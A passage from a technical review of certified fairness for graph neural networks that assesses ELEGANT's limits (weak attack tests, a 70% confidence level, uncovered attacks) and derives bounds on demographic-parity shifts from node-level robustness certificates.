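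Dong and colleagues also attacked ELEGANT on German Credit, using FA-GNN to change links and gradient ascent to change features. ELEGANT had the lowest ΔEO of the four models at every budget. The edge budgets were one, two, four and eight changes, and the certificate held for the first three. But the attack was not designed specifically for ELEGANT, and it was so small that even the undefended GCN's ΔSP rose only from 41.4 at the smallest budget to 42.6 at the largest. The test is therefore weak evidence of how ELEGANT would cope with an attack that does serious damage.

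Several other things weaken the guarantee:

- The confidence level was 70%, compared with 99% in Bojchevski and colleagues' node certificates, so up to 30% of the estimated bounds could be wrong.
- The theorem takes the smallest feature budget over all possible noisy graphs, but the experiments took it over 200 sampled ones. The true minimum could be lower.
- Each test set contained 90% of the same held-out nodes, so any two sets shared at least 89% of their members. A certification rate of 96% is less reassuring than it would be for 100 separate populations.

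Certifying one fairness measure does not protect another. When ELEGANT certified ΔSP for GraphSAGE, ΔEO rose from 3.7 to 7.0 points on Recidivism and from 5.6 to 7.2 on Credit Defaulter. A user can certify ΔEO instead, with certification rates between 80.5% and 100%. But ΔSP needs only the sensitive attribute, while ΔEO also depends on the true labels of the test nodes, which a bank does not have when it decides on new loans.

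ELEGANT leaves accuracy uncertified as well. An attacker could make the model reject everyone, and the indicator would still return 1. It would also return 1 if the attacker changed who in each group gets a loan but kept the approval rates close. The guarantee does not cover poisoning attacks, changes to links between two nodes that the defender did not mark as vulnerable, or fake accounts like NIFA's, which did not exist when the defender marked the vulnerable nodes.

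The computation is manageable. Each certificate took 30,000 runs of the GNN, which raised the total time for a GCN on Credit Defaulter from 41 to 214 seconds.

### What node certificates imply for fairness

Ordinary certificates can also limit the gap between groups, because a certified prediction cannot change. Let $n_s$ be the size of group $s$ and $u_s$ the number of its members without a certificate at a given budget. An attack within that budget can change the group's approval rate by at most $u_s/n_s$, so the signed gap between the groups can shift by at most

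$$\frac{u_0}{n_0}+\frac{u_1}{n_1}.$$

Suppose the predictions for 20 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 50 in the other are uncertified. The first group's approval rate can change by up to 20 percentage points and the second's by up to 40. ΔSP, the gap between the two rates, can therefore shift by up to 60 points, even though 73% of all predictions are certified.

The full 60 points requires an unlucky arrangement. Say the model approves half of each group, so ΔSP is zero. If it currently rejects all 20 uncertified people in the first group and approves all 20 in the second, an attacker who could change every uncertified prediction would raise the first rate to 70% and lower the second to 10%. If it instead approves half of the uncertified people in each group, the first rate can only vary between 40% and 60% and the second between 30% and 70%. ΔSP then stays at or below 30 points. With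 $c_s$ the number of certified approvals in group $s$, the general limit is

$$\Delta_{SP} \le \max\left(\frac{c_0+u_0}{n_0}-\frac{c_1}{n_1},\ \ \frac{c_1+u_1}{n_1}-\frac{c_0}{n_0}\right).$$

A defender knows all of these numbers, so this tighter limit costs nothing extra once the certificates exist.

Both limits assume that one altered graph can change every uncertified prediction, which may be impossible. Collective certificates avoid this assumption by bounding how many predictions can change at once. If at most ten predictions could change in the example, the gap could shift by at most 20 points, the worst case being that all ten are in the smaller group.

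Even so, current certificates are too weak to guarantee much about fairness. Geisler and colleagues' most robust Soft Medoid model had a certified accuracy of 66% against one added link. If 34% of each group were uncertified, ΔSP could shift by up to 68 percentage points. To guarantee a shift below 5 points this way, the certified shares of the two groups would have to average more than 97.5%.

The overall certified share also does not show how the uncertified people are divided between the groups. With the same group sizes and 40 uncertified people, the possible shift is 40 points if they all belong to the larger group and 80 if they all belong to the smaller one. An uneven split is plausible because nodes with few links are easier to attack, and one group may have fewer links than the other, for example if its members joined the network more recently. Readers could calculate these limits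 if researchers published certified accuracy for each group. The calculation for ΔEO is the same but counts only people who truly belong to the positive class.
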